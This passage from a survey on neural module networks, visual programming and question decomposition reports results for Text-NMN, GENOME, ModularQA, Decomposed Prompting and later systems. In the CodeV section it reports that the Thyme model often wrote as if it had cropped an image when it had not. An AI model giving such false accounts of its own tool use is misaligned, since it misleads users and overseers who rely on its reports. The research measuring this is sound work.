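| Text network | Answer F1 | Error score of the modules |
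|---|---|---|
| Program labels only | 65.3 | 11.2 |
| Program and module-output labels | 65.7 | 6.5 |
| Without sorting and comparison modules | 63.8 | 8.4 |

The module-output labels cut the error score from 11.2 to 6.5 without reducing answer quality. The labels came from rules and covered only `find-num` and `find-date`, but the error of `find` also fell from 13.7 to 7.6 and that of `filter` from 16.9 to 10.7. This is probably because `find-num` can return the right numbers only if its input marks the right phrases, so the labels also correct the modules that supply that input.

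Removing the sorting and comparison modules raised the error score from 6.5 to 8.4. Without `find-max-num`, the program for a question about the longest touchdown shrinks to `find[touchdown]`, so `find` has to pick out the longest one. It then does the same on other questions. In a published example, `find[touchdown run]` missed a two-yard touchdown run. Missing modules can therefore stop the remaining ones from doing what their names say, and so can a module that answers directly from the passage without any steps.

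### Do faithful modules generalise better?

If each module does its own job, it should also work in new programs. Subramanian and colleagues tested this on NLVR2 by withholding some kinds of program from training:

- Training programs had at most seven modules, and test programs had more.
- Training programs had at most one `filter`, and test programs had at least two.
- No training program contained both `filter` and `with-relation`, which selects objects by their relation to others, while every test program contained both.

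The more faithful networks did not generalise better. The least faithful one, with Layer-count, tended to do best.

The result on DROP was the opposite. The training questions needed a maximum or a "greater than" comparison, and the test questions needed a minimum or a "less than" comparison. All networks received the correct programs. The network scored 32.3 F1 on the test questions with program labels alone and 78.3 with module-output labels.

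The difference may come from how the modules are designed, though Subramanian and colleagues do not explain it. In Text-NMN, `find-min-num` applies a fixed formula to the links between phrases and numbers that `find-num` has learned. If `find` marks every field goal and each is linked to the right length, the model can answer questions about the shortest without further training. It fails on these questions if `find` has learned to mark only the longest. On NLVR2, Layer-count can partly bypass the program, so a longer or unfamiliar program may cause fewer errors. The faithful network depends on each step, and with an F1 of 0.47 many of its steps are still wrong.

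Marconato and colleagues describe a risk of reusing a part whose name is misleading. A driving system learns from the rule that a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. Its red-light detector could also respond to pedestrians, and every decision to stop would still be correct. If an ambulance then used the same detectors with a new rule that allows it to cross red lights in an emergency, it could fail to stop for pedestrians. Even in the original car, the system would give a red light as its reason for stopping for a pedestrian.

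### Checking the steps of newer systems

In visual programming, a language model writes a program that calls vision models already trained for a known job, such as detecting objects. This avoids one cause of unfaithful modules, because the modules do not have to learn their jobs from the answers. But the survey *Beyond NL2Code* (2026) warns that a valid program can still pass irrelevant evidence through plausible steps, and recent studies have measured how often the steps go wrong.

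Panagopoulou, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Unit Tests for More Robust Visual Programming*, had two experienced Python programmers grade 100 programs that had correctly answered questions about photographs. Only 77% of the programs were fully correct. The abstract gives the share of incorrect programs as 33%, not 23%, and does not explain the difference, so the true share is probably between a quarter and a third.

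Panagopoulou and colleagues then tested programs before using them. A language model describes several test images and gives the expected answer for each, and an image generator produces the images. The system runs five candidate programs on these images and keeps the one that passes the most tests. With this method, 86% of the programs that gave correct answers were fully correct. Annotators judged only 75% of the tests to be right, and the most common fault was an object missing from the generated image.

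When the final answer is wrong, the vision models seem to be a more common cause than the programs. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) reports a manual check of VisProg on 100 examples from each of three datasets. Most errors came from the vision models and very few from the programs. For example, one question was whether a picture showed a plastic laptop or chair. The program correctly located the laptop and used a vision model to check whether it was plastic, but the model gave "no" a probability of 0.69, so the final answer was wrong.

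*Benchmarking Multimodal CoT Reward Model Stepwise by Visual Program* (2025) describes a method for separating these causes automatically. The method runs a program block by block, keeps the value each block returns, and checks each block's logic separately from the output of the vision model it calls.

Other recent systems have no fixed program. A vision-language model reasons in text and calls tools as it goes, for example to crop and enlarge part of an image. Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeV*, tested whether these crops show what the question asks about. They used questions about small objects in large images and had GPT-4o judge each crop. At least one crop contained the object in only 57% of the DeepEyes model's correct answers and 43% of Pixel-Reasoner's. This test is lenient, because one good crop is enough even if the model did not use it. A third model, Thyme, called tools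 in fewer than 10% of its attempts and often wrote as if it had cropped the image when it had not.

A wrong tool output can also lead a model to abandon a correct answer. *ToolGate* (2026) examined 309 calls in which the tool's output was wrong and the model's answer before the call was right. The model switched to a wrong answer in 43 of them (13.9%). In the other 86%, it kept the right answer, so checking only the answers would have missed the tool's error. These figures are rough because two rounds of automatic annotation disagreed on 35% of the calls.

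Hou and colleagues trace the poor crops to rewards that depend on the final answer, or on whether the model called a tool at all. *FaithEyes* (2026) likewise argues that a bonus for calling tools increases the number of calls without making their output more useful. Hou and colleagues instead add a reward for each tool output:

R = λ_acc · r_acc + λ_tool · r_tool

Here r_acc scores the answer and r_tool is the average score of the tool outputs. A judge model scores each output using only the question and that output, not the model's reasoning. The weight λ_tool is smaller than λ_acc, so the answer counts most.

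The resulting model, CodeV, produced relevant crops 1.3 to 2 times as often as the other tool-using models. It also scored 84.8% on one of the visual search tests, against 75.0% for the model it started from. Training rewarded almost the same property that the faithfulness test measures, though a different judge scored it, so the higher rate of relevant crops partly reflects what the model was trained to do. The accuracy gain is more independent evidence. Training with a reward for answers alone gave an average of 67.5 on perception tests and 51.2 on reasoning tests, compared with 69.7 and 54.2 for the full reward.

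## What happens when a question needs a module nobody built?

Even if every module works as named, a module network can answer only questions that its set of modules covers. "What color is the object with a unique shape?" is easy for a person looking at a CLEVR scene, but Johnson and colleagues point out that their system has no module for finding a shape that occurs only once. CLEVR's `unique` function doesn't help, because it only extracts the object from a selection that already contains just one.

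In 2017, Johnson and colleagues suggested adding loops and if/then steps. A program could then go through the shapes in turn, count the objects of each shape and keep the shape that has only one object. In a scene with two cubes, two cylinders and a sphere, it would keep the sphere and report its colour. The existing modules could then in principle express any program, so nobody would have to build new ones, but the program generator would have to learn to write much more complicated programs. They left this as an open problem, along with finding and learning new modules automatically.

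Text-NMN has a similar gap. For "Who caught the most touchdown passes?", the parser produced `relocate(find-max-num(find))`, which returns whoever caught the longest pass. The right program would count each player's passes and compare the counts, but no module does this.

Some gaps look easier to fill than others. "Which racial groups are smaller than 2%?" needs a module that keeps only the phrases whose number meets a condition, which is close to what `filter` and `find-num` already do. Keeping a tally for each player is harder. An attention map cannot record that one player has two passes and another has one, so this would take a new data type as well as new modules. "How many points did the Packers fall behind during the game?" depends on the other team's score, which the question doesn't mention. Gupta and colleagues say it is not always clear how to design interpretable modules for such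 operations.

Text-NMN scored slightly higher than MTMSN on the quarter of DROP chosen to suit its modules. On the complete validation set, with one more module for adding or subtracting two numbers, it scored 65.4 F1, compared with 72.8 for MTMSN. In a manual review, most of its errors came from reasoning the modules could not express.

### Why uncovered questions harm the other modules

Training on a question that needs a missing module can damage modules that worked, whereas leaving it unanswered would affect only that question. Suppose a passage reports that Adams caught touchdown passes of 5 and 12 yards and Cole caught one of 40 yards. The answer to "Who caught the most touchdown passes?" is Adams, but the parser's program looks for the longest pass, which Cole caught.

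If `find` puts a third of its weight on each pass, `find-max-num` gives Cole's pass 70% of the weight and Adams's two passes 30%. Training adjusts the modules to make "Adams" more probable. It can do this by making `find` put only 0.1 on Cole's pass and 0.45 on each of the others. Cole's share then falls to 27%, and the system answers "Adams". But `find` now gives one of the three touchdown passes very little weight, so the answer to "How many touchdown passes were there?" is likely to be two instead of three. Training could also make `find-num` link Adams's passes to the wrong lengths, or make `relocate` favour names that appear often.

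Spurious programs cause similar damage on questions that the module inventory does cover, but training can eventually favor a correct program for those questions. When no available program is correct, training applies the whole correction to wrong ones.

Gupta and colleagues give this as their reason for training on a subset. They also blame it for part of the 7.4-point gap to MTMSN on the full data, where `find` sometimes marked the wrong phrases and `find-num` picked the wrong numbers. They did not measure how much of the gap comes from this damage and how much from missing modules.

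### A module that answers directly

One obvious solution is to add a module for everything else. In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian and colleagues tried this with `extract-answer`, which predicts the first and last words of the answer directly from BERT's word vectors. When no other program fits a question, the parser can choose this module alone. They trained Text-NMN with and without it, in both cases without any correct programs to learn from.

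| | Without `extract-answer` | With `extract-answer` |
|---|---|---|
| Answer F1 on DROP | 60.8 | 63.5 |
| Error score, all modules | 6.9 | 9.5 |
| `find` | 8.1 | 13.3 |
| `filter` | 7.3 | 9.5 |
| `relocate` | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| `find-max-num`, `find-min-num` | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| `find-num`, `find-date` | 8.5 | 9.9 |

The `extract-answer` shortcut raised F1 by 2.7 points, less than a quarter of the gap to MTMSN's 72.8, and every other type of module got worse. Subramanian and colleagues give two reasons for the decline. When the parser chooses `extract-answer`, the other modules get no training from that question. BERT's weights also learn to do the reasoning internally, so the word vectors that all the modules take as input already contain partial answers.

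Gupta and colleagues had warned that a direct-answer module would also draw the parser away from programs that could have answered the question. This is hard to avoid early in training. A module that reads the answer straight from BERT's vectors probably becomes useful sooner than a chain of four modules that all have to work, so it receives most of each training update. Training the parser on correct programs for more questions would counter this, but those programs are expensive to collect.

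### Adding arithmetic by hand

The most direct remedy is to build the missing module. Chen and colleagues did this in 2022 for addition and subtraction. They estimate that nearly 40% of DROP questions need these operations. Each of their two modules takes two probability distributions over the numbers in the passage. For each possible result, the module adds up the probabilities of the number pairs that produce it, much as `time-diff` does with dates.

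In one example, the passage contains 1, 5, 7 and 11, and the probabilities that each is the first number are 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3, respectively. A difference of 4 can come from 5 − 1 or 11 − 7. If the second number is 1 with probability 0.6 and 7 with probability 0.2, the probability that the difference is 4 is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.30.

When a question requires arithmetic on three numbers, the parser nests the modules. For example, one question asks how many more Greek citizens there were than Albanian and Bulgarian citizens combined. The program adds 480,824 and 75,915, then subtracts the sum from 9,903,268 to get 9,346,529. The sum does not appear in the passage, so the subtraction module has to work with a new list of possible values.

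Chen and colleagues added more than 5,000 arithmetic questions to Gupta and colleagues' subset and trained all the systems on the combined set. The table shows F1 scores.

| | Original Text-NMN | With arithmetic modules | NumNet (no modules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-number arithmetic | 0.8 | 67.9 | 71.5 |
| Three-number arithmetic | 0.3 | 41.2 | 35.8 |
| All questions | 57.5 | 75.2 | 72.3 |

The original system cannot express these sums, so it scores near zero on them, and most of the overall gain comes from covering more types of question. NumNet is still better at two-number arithmetic, and the modular system's lead on three-number arithmetic amounts to about four of the 66 test questions.

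The new modules may also hurt the rest of the system. The extra questions did not improve results on the original question types, and Chen and colleagues suspect the parser became less accurate once it had more programs to choose from.

People had to supply the two modules and the word patterns that pick out suitable questions, such as "how many more" and "how many ... combined". The patterns matched about 5,400 questions, or roughly 6% of DROP, far fewer than the 40% that Chen and colleagues say need arithmetic. The modules also work only with numbers printed in the passage, so they cannot subtract one count from another, which may be needed to answer how many more field goals one kicker made than another.

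### One module that follows recipes

The number of modules grows quickly as questions become more varied. CLEVR needs 25 functions, while GQA's questions about photographs need 48. *Meta Module Network for Compositional Visual Reasoning* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2019) replaced the separate modules with one general module that receives, each time it runs, a description of the function to perform.

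The description, called a recipe, is a short list of keys and values. For example, `Function: relate; Geometric: to the left` is a recipe for finding objects in a certain position, and `Function: filter; Type: color; Attribute: pink` is one for finding the pink ones. The network turns the recipe into a vector and uses it to select what it needs, first from the outputs of earlier steps and then from the image. All functions share the same weights, so adding a function doesn't enlarge the network. A recipe with K keys and N possible values for each can describe up to N^K functions.

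Because similar functions have similar recipes, the module may be able to carry out a function it was not trained on. The researchers tested this by removing all training questions that used any of four functions. In the table, "separate modules" means a conventional module network, whose module for a removed function still has its random starting weights. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

| Held-out function | Separate modules | General module, function unseen | General module, function in training |
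|---|---|---|---|
| `verify_shape` | 50 | 61 | 74 |
| `relate_name` | 5 | 23 | 49 |
| `filter_location` | 50 | 77 | 86 |
| `choose_name` | 50 | 62 | 79 |

The general module did better than chance on all four held-out functions, but on three of them it gained only about 40 to 45% of the improvement that ordinary training would have brought. The held-out functions also closely resembled familiar ones. For example, `verify_shape` combines parts of `verify_size` and `filter_shape`, which could both appear in training. A recipe for finding a unique shape would need a key or value for uniqueness, and the module could not have learned its meaning from any training question.

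On GQA as a whole, the Meta Module Network scored 60.8%, compared with 55.7% for a conventional module network and 60.3% for LXMERT, which had trained on much more data. The Meta Module Network's score depended on extensive annotation, with a correct program for every training question and a scene graph for every training image, listing its objects, their properties and their relations. Running the program on the scene graph gave the region each step should select, and the module was trained to match it. This module-output supervision raised accuracy from 58.1% to 60.4% on GQA's development questions.

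### Modules that a system writes or learns itself

Other researchers have tried to build modules automatically. In *Structure Learning for Neural Module Networks*, Pahuja, Fu and colleagues (2019) used training to determine how each module combines elementary arithmetic operations. The resulting modules perform about as well as hand-designed ones. In *Visual Reasoning by Progressive Module Networks*, Kim, Tapaswi and Fidler (2018) gave each new task its own module, which learns to call the modules for simpler tasks and combine their results. With this method, someone still has to choose the tasks and decide which are simple enough to come first.

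In *GENOME* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2023), a language model writes the missing module as code. The model first checks whether the existing modules can answer a training question. If they can't, it specifies the inputs and outputs of a new module and writes several versions. The system runs these on training examples, returns any error messages to the model for repair, and stores a version only if it passes a set share of the tests. Later programs can use it like any other module.

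GENOME's tests of new modules work only if there are enough examples. On a task of finding the object a phrase describes, GENOME scored 62.3% without new modules. Its score fell to 49.4% when it built modules from 10 examples, then rose to 67.0% with 50 and 67.1% with 100. With 10 examples, a module can evidently pass its tests without doing the intended job, just as a spurious program can give the right answer. GENOME also needs ready-made vision models, a starting set of hand-written modules and a separate prompt for each kind of task.

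More recent systems build their libraries from experience. *Transductive Visual Programming* (2025) turns code from solved problems into new tools and reuses them on unseen spatial tasks, and *Learning Reusable Agent Subroutines from Experience* (2026) describes a library built from an agent's successful runs. In *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a single small language model to both write and use tools. The model writes a tool from four solved examples, and the tool then has to answer 16 harder questions of the same type, so a tool that fits only the easy examples earns little reward.

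This model answered about 80% of questions correctly on ten kinds of puzzle that were not in its training, compared with 76.5% for the best competing method. It also scored 42.6% on GQA without training on images, 7.6 points more than the best alternative built on the same language model. But it had to be given three vision functions for GQA, and its training relied on puzzles whose answers a program can check exactly. Few questions about photographs or newspaper reports can be checked this way.

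*Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* (Hara and Watanabe, 2026) gives the strongest guarantee that a learned module works as intended. Its system learns small networks for rules about family trees and graphs, such as "x is a grandparent". It extracts a logical formula from each network's weights and tries to prove that the formula matches the intended rule on every possible input, ignoring rounding errors. Networks that pass become modules for later tasks. One such network checks whether two points in a graph are within six steps of each other. It combines earlier modules for two and four steps, in the opposite order from the researchers' own formula.

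Ten attempts at each of 14 tasks produced 96 proven modules out of a possible 140, with at least one for every task. Ordinary testing would have been less reliable, because two networks made no errors on the validation and test data but worked only if the graph contained at least one point that was not red.

However, the checker in these experiments is given the target rule. Hara and Watanabe also supplied the basic operations and specified which earlier modules each task could use. In a separate experiment with two simple rules, they replaced the full rule with weaker checks. A checker that tested only general properties, such as symmetry, accepted all 20 networks when its feedback was used in training, but 12 were wrong. A checker that compared outputs on eight small graphs accepted 17, of which two were wrong. If someone can write down the full rule, a computer can run it directly without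 learning. Hara and Watanabe note that they have not yet compared their method with this option.

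## Can existing question-answering models serve as the modules?

A new module is worth building only if no existing system does its job. By 2020, models trained on simple factual questions could find a name or a date in a paragraph, and subtracting two numbers needs no training. *Text Modular Networks* (Khot, Khashabi and colleagues, 2020) proposed using such systems as the modules. A Text Modular Network (TMN) splits a complex question into simpler ones in plain language, sends each to one of these systems and uses the answers to choose the next sub-question.

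Despite the similar name, this design has little in common with Text-NMN.

| | Text-NMN | Text Modular Network |
|---|---|---|
| Modules | Small parts of one network, most of them trained for the task | Finished models or ordinary programs, used as black boxes |
| What passes between modules | Attention maps, and probabilities over numbers or dates | Questions and answers in plain language |
| Uncertainty | Carried from module to module | Each module returns one answer, and the system compares several sequences of questions |
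| What training changes | The parser, the modules and the word vectors | Only the parts that write the sub-questions and rank the results |

Training does not change the modules, so a module cannot start doing another module's job, as Layer-count did on NLVR2, and questions that need a missing operation cannot damage the modules that work. However, backpropagation cannot carry an error in the final answer back through plain text, so the part that writes the sub-questions needs its own training examples, which neither DROP nor HotpotQA contains.

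### Sub-questions in place of a layout

Khot and colleagues built a TMN called ModularQA for DROP and HotpotQA. It has two modules. One is RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, trained on SQuAD, a set of more than 100,000 factual questions about paragraphs. Its training included questions that the paragraph does not answer, so it can also return "no answer". The other module is a small Python calculator with three operations:

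- `diff(X, Y, Z)` gives the difference between two numbers or dates, with Z as the unit (days, months or years).
- `not(X)` gives 100 − X, for percentages.
- `if_then(X < Y, Z, W)` returns Z if the condition holds and W if it does not. It also accepts > and ≠.

A next-question generator takes the place of the parser. At step i it chooses a module t_i and writes a sub-question q_i, and the module answers it:

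⟨t_i, q_i⟩ = D(q_c, q_1, a_1, …, q_{i−1}, a_{i−1})

a_i = A_{t_i}(q_i, p)

Here D is the generator, A_{t_i} is the chosen module, q_c is the complex question and p is the passage. The process stops when the generator outputs an end marker, and the last answer becomes the answer to q_c.

One DROP passage reports that the services sector "decreased by 7.8 percent in 2002, before rebounding in 2003". The question is how many years the sector took to rebound. ModularQA can answer it in three steps:

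1. "In what year did the services sector rebound?" goes to the SQuAD model, which returns 2003.
2. "When did the services sector start to take a dip?" goes to the same model, which returns 2002.
3. `diff(2003, 2002)` goes to the calculator, which returns 1.

The complex question has no word for the decline, so the generator had to add "start to take a dip". Text-NMN's `find` would have had no question words describing the decline to use. Earlier systems that split a question into pieces of its own text could not have produced this sub-question.

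Later sub-questions can also depend on earlier answers. One HotpotQA question asks how many children's books the writer of the sitcom *Maid Marian and her Merry Men* has written. The SQuAD model first returns "Tony Robinson", and the generator then writes "How many children's books has Tony Robinson written?" Jiang and Bansal's network instead passes the intermediate answer forward as a vector that people can't read.

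### Learning what a module can answer

A sub-question is useful only if some module can answer it. Researchers had already paid people to break complex questions into steps, but those steps were not tailored to particular modules. For instance, "Which is longer?" is a sensible step, but the calculator cannot answer it. Khot and colleagues instead used each module's training data to learn what kinds of questions it can answer.

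1. **Question model.** They trained BART, a language model that turns one text into another, to work backwards on SQuAD. Its input is a paragraph, an answer and some important words from the question, and its output is the question. They mixed in two to seven irrelevant words per question, so the model learned to cope with poor hints.
2. **Hints.** For each step of a complex question, rules supply the same three inputs. In the services example, the answer hints are 2003, 2002 and 1. The word hints for the first two steps are "service", "sector", "year" and "rebound".
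3. **Checking.** The question model writes five questions per step, and the system keeps those to which the SQuAD model gives the expected answer. For the calculator, the system lists all the possible expressions and keeps those with the right result.
4. **Filtering.** The system discards a chain of sub-questions if it adds too many new words, leaves out too many words of the original question or never uses one of its intermediate answers.
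5. **Training the generator.** The remaining chains, up to 50 per complex question, become training examples for another BART model, the next-question generator.

The filter in step 4 removes questions that are valid but impossible to learn from. For "When was the 44th US President born?", the question model could write "Who was the 44th President from Hawaii?" The SQuAD model would return the right person, but nothing in the original question would lead the generator to mention Hawaii.

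ModularQA uses the hints only to build training data. At test time, the generator receives the complex question and the answers so far.

### Where the designer's knowledge comes back

ModularQA needs no human-written sub-questions, which Khot and colleagues present as one of its main advantages. But people wrote the rules that produce the hints, and they first had to sort the questions into five kinds.

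| Kind of question | Example | Source of the intermediate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | How many days before X did Y happen? | Every pair of numbers or dates in the passage whose difference is the final answer |
| Comparison | Which event happened before, X or Y? | Numbers or dates mentioned close to X and to Y |
| Complementation | What percent is not X? | A number equal to 100 minus the final answer |
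| Composition | Where was the 44th President born? | The title of the article with the answer, if the other article mentions it |
| Conjunction | Who acted as X and directed Y? | The final answer, for both sub-questions |

Word patterns such as "how many ... longer ... than" identify the difference questions. A second list of patterns excludes questions with phrases such as "how many touchdown" or "longest", because those questions need counting or a maximum. The composition and conjunction rules also rely on HotpotQA's labels for the two articles that contain the evidence.

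The resulting scope is narrow. Khot and colleagues found about 14,400 DROP training questions that fit, or 18.7% of the training set, which is less than the quarter of DROP that Text-NMN covered. They used all of HotpotQA for testing, including questions the two modules cannot answer.

The rules found hints for 89% of questions and a chain that reached the right answer for 50%. The trained generator wrote chains for all the questions, and 81% of them led to the right answer, so it did better than its training data.

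Some hints are wrong. If the passage also mentioned that exports fell in 1998 and recovered in 1999, the difference rule would propose that pair too, because those years also differ by 1. This is the problem of spurious programs again, but here the system is partly protected, because the question model would have to write a question that uses the words "services sector" and still gets the answer 1999 from the SQuAD model, which should be difficult.

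### Why the best next question is not enough

ModularQA could simply use the most probable sub-question at each step. Instead it runs a best-first search, which keeps many partial chains and extends the most promising one. It samples 10 to 15 first questions (the paper gives both figures), half as many for each second step, and so on. Each finished chain u gets a score, and the lowest score wins:

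score(u) = θ(u) + 10 · δ(u)

θ(u) is the number of new words in the sub-questions divided by the number of words in the original question. δ(u) is the probability, according to a separate RoBERTa classifier, that the chain is a bad one. Suppose one chain has θ = 0.1 and δ = 0.6, and another has θ = 0.3 and δ = 0.1. The scores are 6.1 and 1.3, so the second chain wins although it adds more words. A partial chain has no δ yet, and θ cannot fall as the chain grows. The search can therefore drop any partial chain that already scores worse than a finished one.

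| F1 | DROP subset | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Full search | 87.9 | 61.8 |
| Search without the classifier | 80.5 | 57.5 |
| Most probable question at each step (greedy) | 60.2 | 42.4 |

Without search, the DROP score fell by 27.7 points. (The paper's text gives the drop as 18 points, which does not match its scores.) Khot and colleagues explain that the module often cannot answer the most probable sub-question but could have answered a different wording of it.

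One bad sub-question can then lead to errors in every later step. If the generator produced a question about when the services sector began, the SQuAD model might return no answer, leaving the calculator with only one number. If the SQuAD model returned an unrelated year, the calculator would use that year in the subtraction instead. Unlike Text-NMN's modules, ModularQA's each return a single piece of text, so alternatives are kept only in other chains.

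The classifier's training data labels a chain as good if its final answer is roughly right, so the classifier can learn to prefer chains that reach the right answer by accident. This did not seem to happen often. Of the 40 questions that Khot and colleagues checked by hand, ModularQA answered 28 correctly, and 93% of those had a valid chain.

### Results against specialised systems

On the DROP subset, ModularQA scored 87.9 and NumNet+V2, a stronger version of NumNet, scored 91.6. Almost all of the gap came from comparison questions, where ModularQA scored 81.0 and NumNet+V2 scored 94.5. Their scores on differences and complements were within about a point of each other. BART without decomposition scored 28.0 overall and 7.7 on differences, so ModularQA's calculator mattered. On the questions that both ModularQA and Text-NMN cover, ModularQA scored 92.5 and Text-NMN scored 79.1.

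Results were worse on HotpotQA, where ModularQA scored 61.8, well below the 75.5 of Quark, a reader without modules, and slightly below the 63.1 of Jiang and Bansal's network. DecompRC, a 2019 system that splits questions into parts and learned from human decompositions, scored 70.3.

Khot and colleagues suggest that Quark and DecompRC exploit shortcuts in the data, and HotpotQA does have many. But their own error analysis points to another cause. In 65% of ModularQA's HotpotQA errors, an intermediate question had several answers or a yes-or-no answer. Neither of its modules can return those, so ModularQA, like earlier module networks, lacks modules that some questions need.

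Both DROP systems also did worse on a contrast set, in which experts had made small changes to test questions. On the 239 questions within ModularQA's scope, ModularQA scored 63.3 F1, 25 points below its usual score, and NumNet+V2 scored 56.2, 35 points below its usual score. ModularQA therefore seems less dependent on familiar wording, though it is far from robust.

With less training data, the order also changed.

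| DROP training questions | 14,448 | 8,782 | 2,596 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModularQA (F1) | 87.8 | 89.3 | 87.0 |
| NumNet+V2 (F1) | 91.6 | 88.3 | 85.4 |

ModularQA's score hardly changes with the amount of training data, presumably because its modules are already trained. Both systems were first trained on SQuAD. For the smallest training set, however, Khot and colleagues compensated for the smaller number of questions by sampling three times as many sub-questions per step.

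Crowd workers compared the explanations of ModularQA and DecompRC side by side on 155 HotpotQA questions, with five people judging each question. The majority found ModularQA's explanation easier to understand for 78% of the questions, trusted its answer more for 67% and preferred its explanation for 68%. The study compared ModularQA with only one other system, on questions chosen because both systems had produced a chain. Like the clarity ratings for Stack-NMN, these judgments don't measure whether the steps are correct. The steps shown are the ones ModularQA used to reach its answer, though, since each module received only the sub-question and the text.

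### Which part fails

Khot and colleagues sorted 30 wrong DROP answers by cause:

- In 16 cases the sub-questions were at fault. In five of these, the classifier preferred a wrong chain to the correct one. In three, a sub-question left out something essential, such as "When did Killgrew marry?" instead of "When did Killgrew marry Catherine?" In another three, the search failed to sample a good chain that existed.
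- In 10 cases a module failed. The SQuAD model gave a wrong, partial or missing answer six times, and the calculator could not read a date range such as "1683-99" four times.
- The other four questions were outside the system's scope or assumed something that the passage did not state.

Choosing the questions was thus a bigger problem than answering them. Khot and colleagues suggested using REINFORCE to train the question generator and the modules together, but the modules would then no longer stay fixed.

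A year later, Khot, Richardson and colleagues (2021) introduced the CommaQA benchmark in *Hey AI, Can You Solve Complex Tasks by Talking to Agents?* They considered DROP and HotpotQA poor tests for this kind of system because some questions have shortcuts and others need abilities that no existing model had. CommaQA uses invented facts about people and things with made-up names, and its modules are Python functions that never make mistakes but accept only certain wordings.

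A TMN trained with the correct chain for every question correctly answered 100% of the CommaQA questions with search and 70.5% without it. The modules were perfect, so the drop came entirely from the choice of questions to ask them. Similar-sounding questions in CommaQA can need different chains, depending on the facts available, and without search the system cannot go back after choosing the wrong one.

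Without the correct chains, the same system averaged only 5.7% accuracy. It tried ten random sub-questions at each step and kept the chains that happened to reach the right answer. With 20 candidates per step, one of the three question sets became solvable after about 700,000 calls to the modules, but two million calls did not help with the other two. The hint rules in ModularQA had made this search manageable, so they are essential to the method even though the system never uses them at test time.

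The TMN trained with correct chains scored 79.4% and 97.6% on two test sets of new combinations of familiar steps. A main cause of error on the first set was the generator's wording. It wrote "Who are the directors in the movie ...?" where the module accepted only "Which movies has ... directed?"

### Prompts instead of a trained generator

Language models that follow a few examples removed the need for hint rules. In *Decomposed Prompting*, Khot, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) started from Text Modular Networks and described the need for special training data as a bottleneck. They replaced the generator with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, prompted with a handful of worked decompositions. Each step names a handler, their word for a module, and gives it a sub-question. A handler can be another prompt with its own examples, a conventional program such as a search engine, or a further decomposition.

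To join the first letters of the words in "Jack Ryan", for example, the decomposer uses one handler to split the text into words, another to find the first letter of each word, and a third to join "J" and "R" with a space. GPT-3 was bad at finding, say, the third letter of a word, so the researchers split that step into listing the letters with their positions and picking one. A handler can also call the whole procedure on a smaller input. To reverse a long list, it reverses each half, and keeps halving until the pieces are short enough for GPT-3 to reverse directly.

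On the letter task, this method's accuracy stayed close to 100% as the number of words grew, while a single prompt that spelled out the same steps became less accurate. The method also works with search. For "In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured?", one sub-question finds the roller coaster's maker, Mack Rides, and the next finds that company's country, Germany. On three sets of such questions, this beat a single search with the full question in every case except HotpotQA with the larger model, Codex, where the two were level.

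The largest gains on arithmetic word problems, 14 and 17 points, came from a handler that only picks the final number out of a worked solution. These gains are due more to fixing formatting mistakes than to better reasoning.

On the letter task and CommaQA, Khot and colleagues found errors only in the handlers, not in the decompositions, the opposite of ModularQA's pattern. But these tasks have obvious steps, and the researchers had written example decompositions for them. They still had to choose the handlers and write their prompts. For the search questions, they wrote decompositions for 20 training questions instead of rules for thousands.

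### Do strong models still need sub-questions?

A model that can do all the steps internally may gain nothing from answering sub-questions separately. Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, tested this with nine models on 1,433 questions, without giving the models any documents. They checked every decomposition by hand so that a bad plan could not cause an error. Answering the sub-questions one at a time raised Llama 70B's score from 45.5% to 68.3% on one dataset. But it lowered the score of GPT-5.1, the strongest model tested, from 73.7% to 70.7% on HotpotQA and from 53.9% to 46.1% on MuSiQue, whose questions need up to four facts.

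Decomposing questions was still useful for detecting errors. When GPT-5.1's direct and step-by-step answers disagreed, the direct answer was often wrong. On HotpotQA, checking for disagreement detected errors better than asking the model whether it was sure, with an F1 of 0.64 against 0.51.

Sub-questions help more when the model has to search for the facts. In *Think Big, Search Small*, Cai, Zhao and Li (2026) compared a single searching model with a pair in which one model writes sub-questions and the other searches for each answer and returns a brief report. All six models they tried scored higher on exactly correct answers when the work was split this way, by 4.5 to 8.6 points, and the strongest model gained the least.

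They then varied the two roles separately. Replacing a 1.7-billion-parameter question writer with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a far larger model, raised exact answers from 27.9% to 39.2%. The same upgrade for the answering model added 2.6 points. One question asked for an earl's paternal grandmother, but the small question writer asked for his mother instead of his father. The answering model correctly found the mother, so the final answer was wrong even though every search had succeeded.

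Cai and colleagues also tested the central idea of Text Modular Networks, that an existing model can serve as a module. They used Search-R1, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to answer complex questions by searching. A language model judged 54.6% of the system's answers correct with this module, compared with 57.4% with the untrained 1.7-billion-parameter model. Search-R1 tended to plan and search again when it received a simple sub-question. After training on suitable sub-questions, the small model reached 61.7%, slightly more than DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the same role. A module's training thus has to match the questions it will receive. ModularQA addressed the same problem by training its question models to ask questions that suited the existing modules.

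*DeFT-RAG* (Kang and Li, 2026) also returns to ModularQA's step-by-step scheme, generating one sub-question at a time from the original question and the answers so far. Kang and Li argue that this avoids several errors of systems that plan all the steps in advance, such as searching for "the performer" before finding out who that is. For a question about the guitarist on the *Top Gun* theme, one such system planned to look up the composer's record label. On HotpotQA with GPT-4o-mini, *DeFT-RAG* answered 87.4% of questions correctly, against 84.0% for the next best method and 79.9% for a single search. With a newer model, it led the next best method by less than a percentage point.

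Plain-language sub-questions also have reusable answers, an advantage over attention maps. When Kang and Li stored the answers from 1,000 MuSiQue questions, they could answer 23.1% of the sub-questions by reusing them, without losing accuracy.

Long inputs are another case where a strong model benefits. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let GPT-5 write code that splits a long text and sends questions about the pieces to the smaller GPT-5-mini. On a task that requires comparing nearly all pairs of entries in a text, GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 and this system scored 58.0. Most of the gain came from handling the text with code, since a version that could not call the smaller model scored 43.9.

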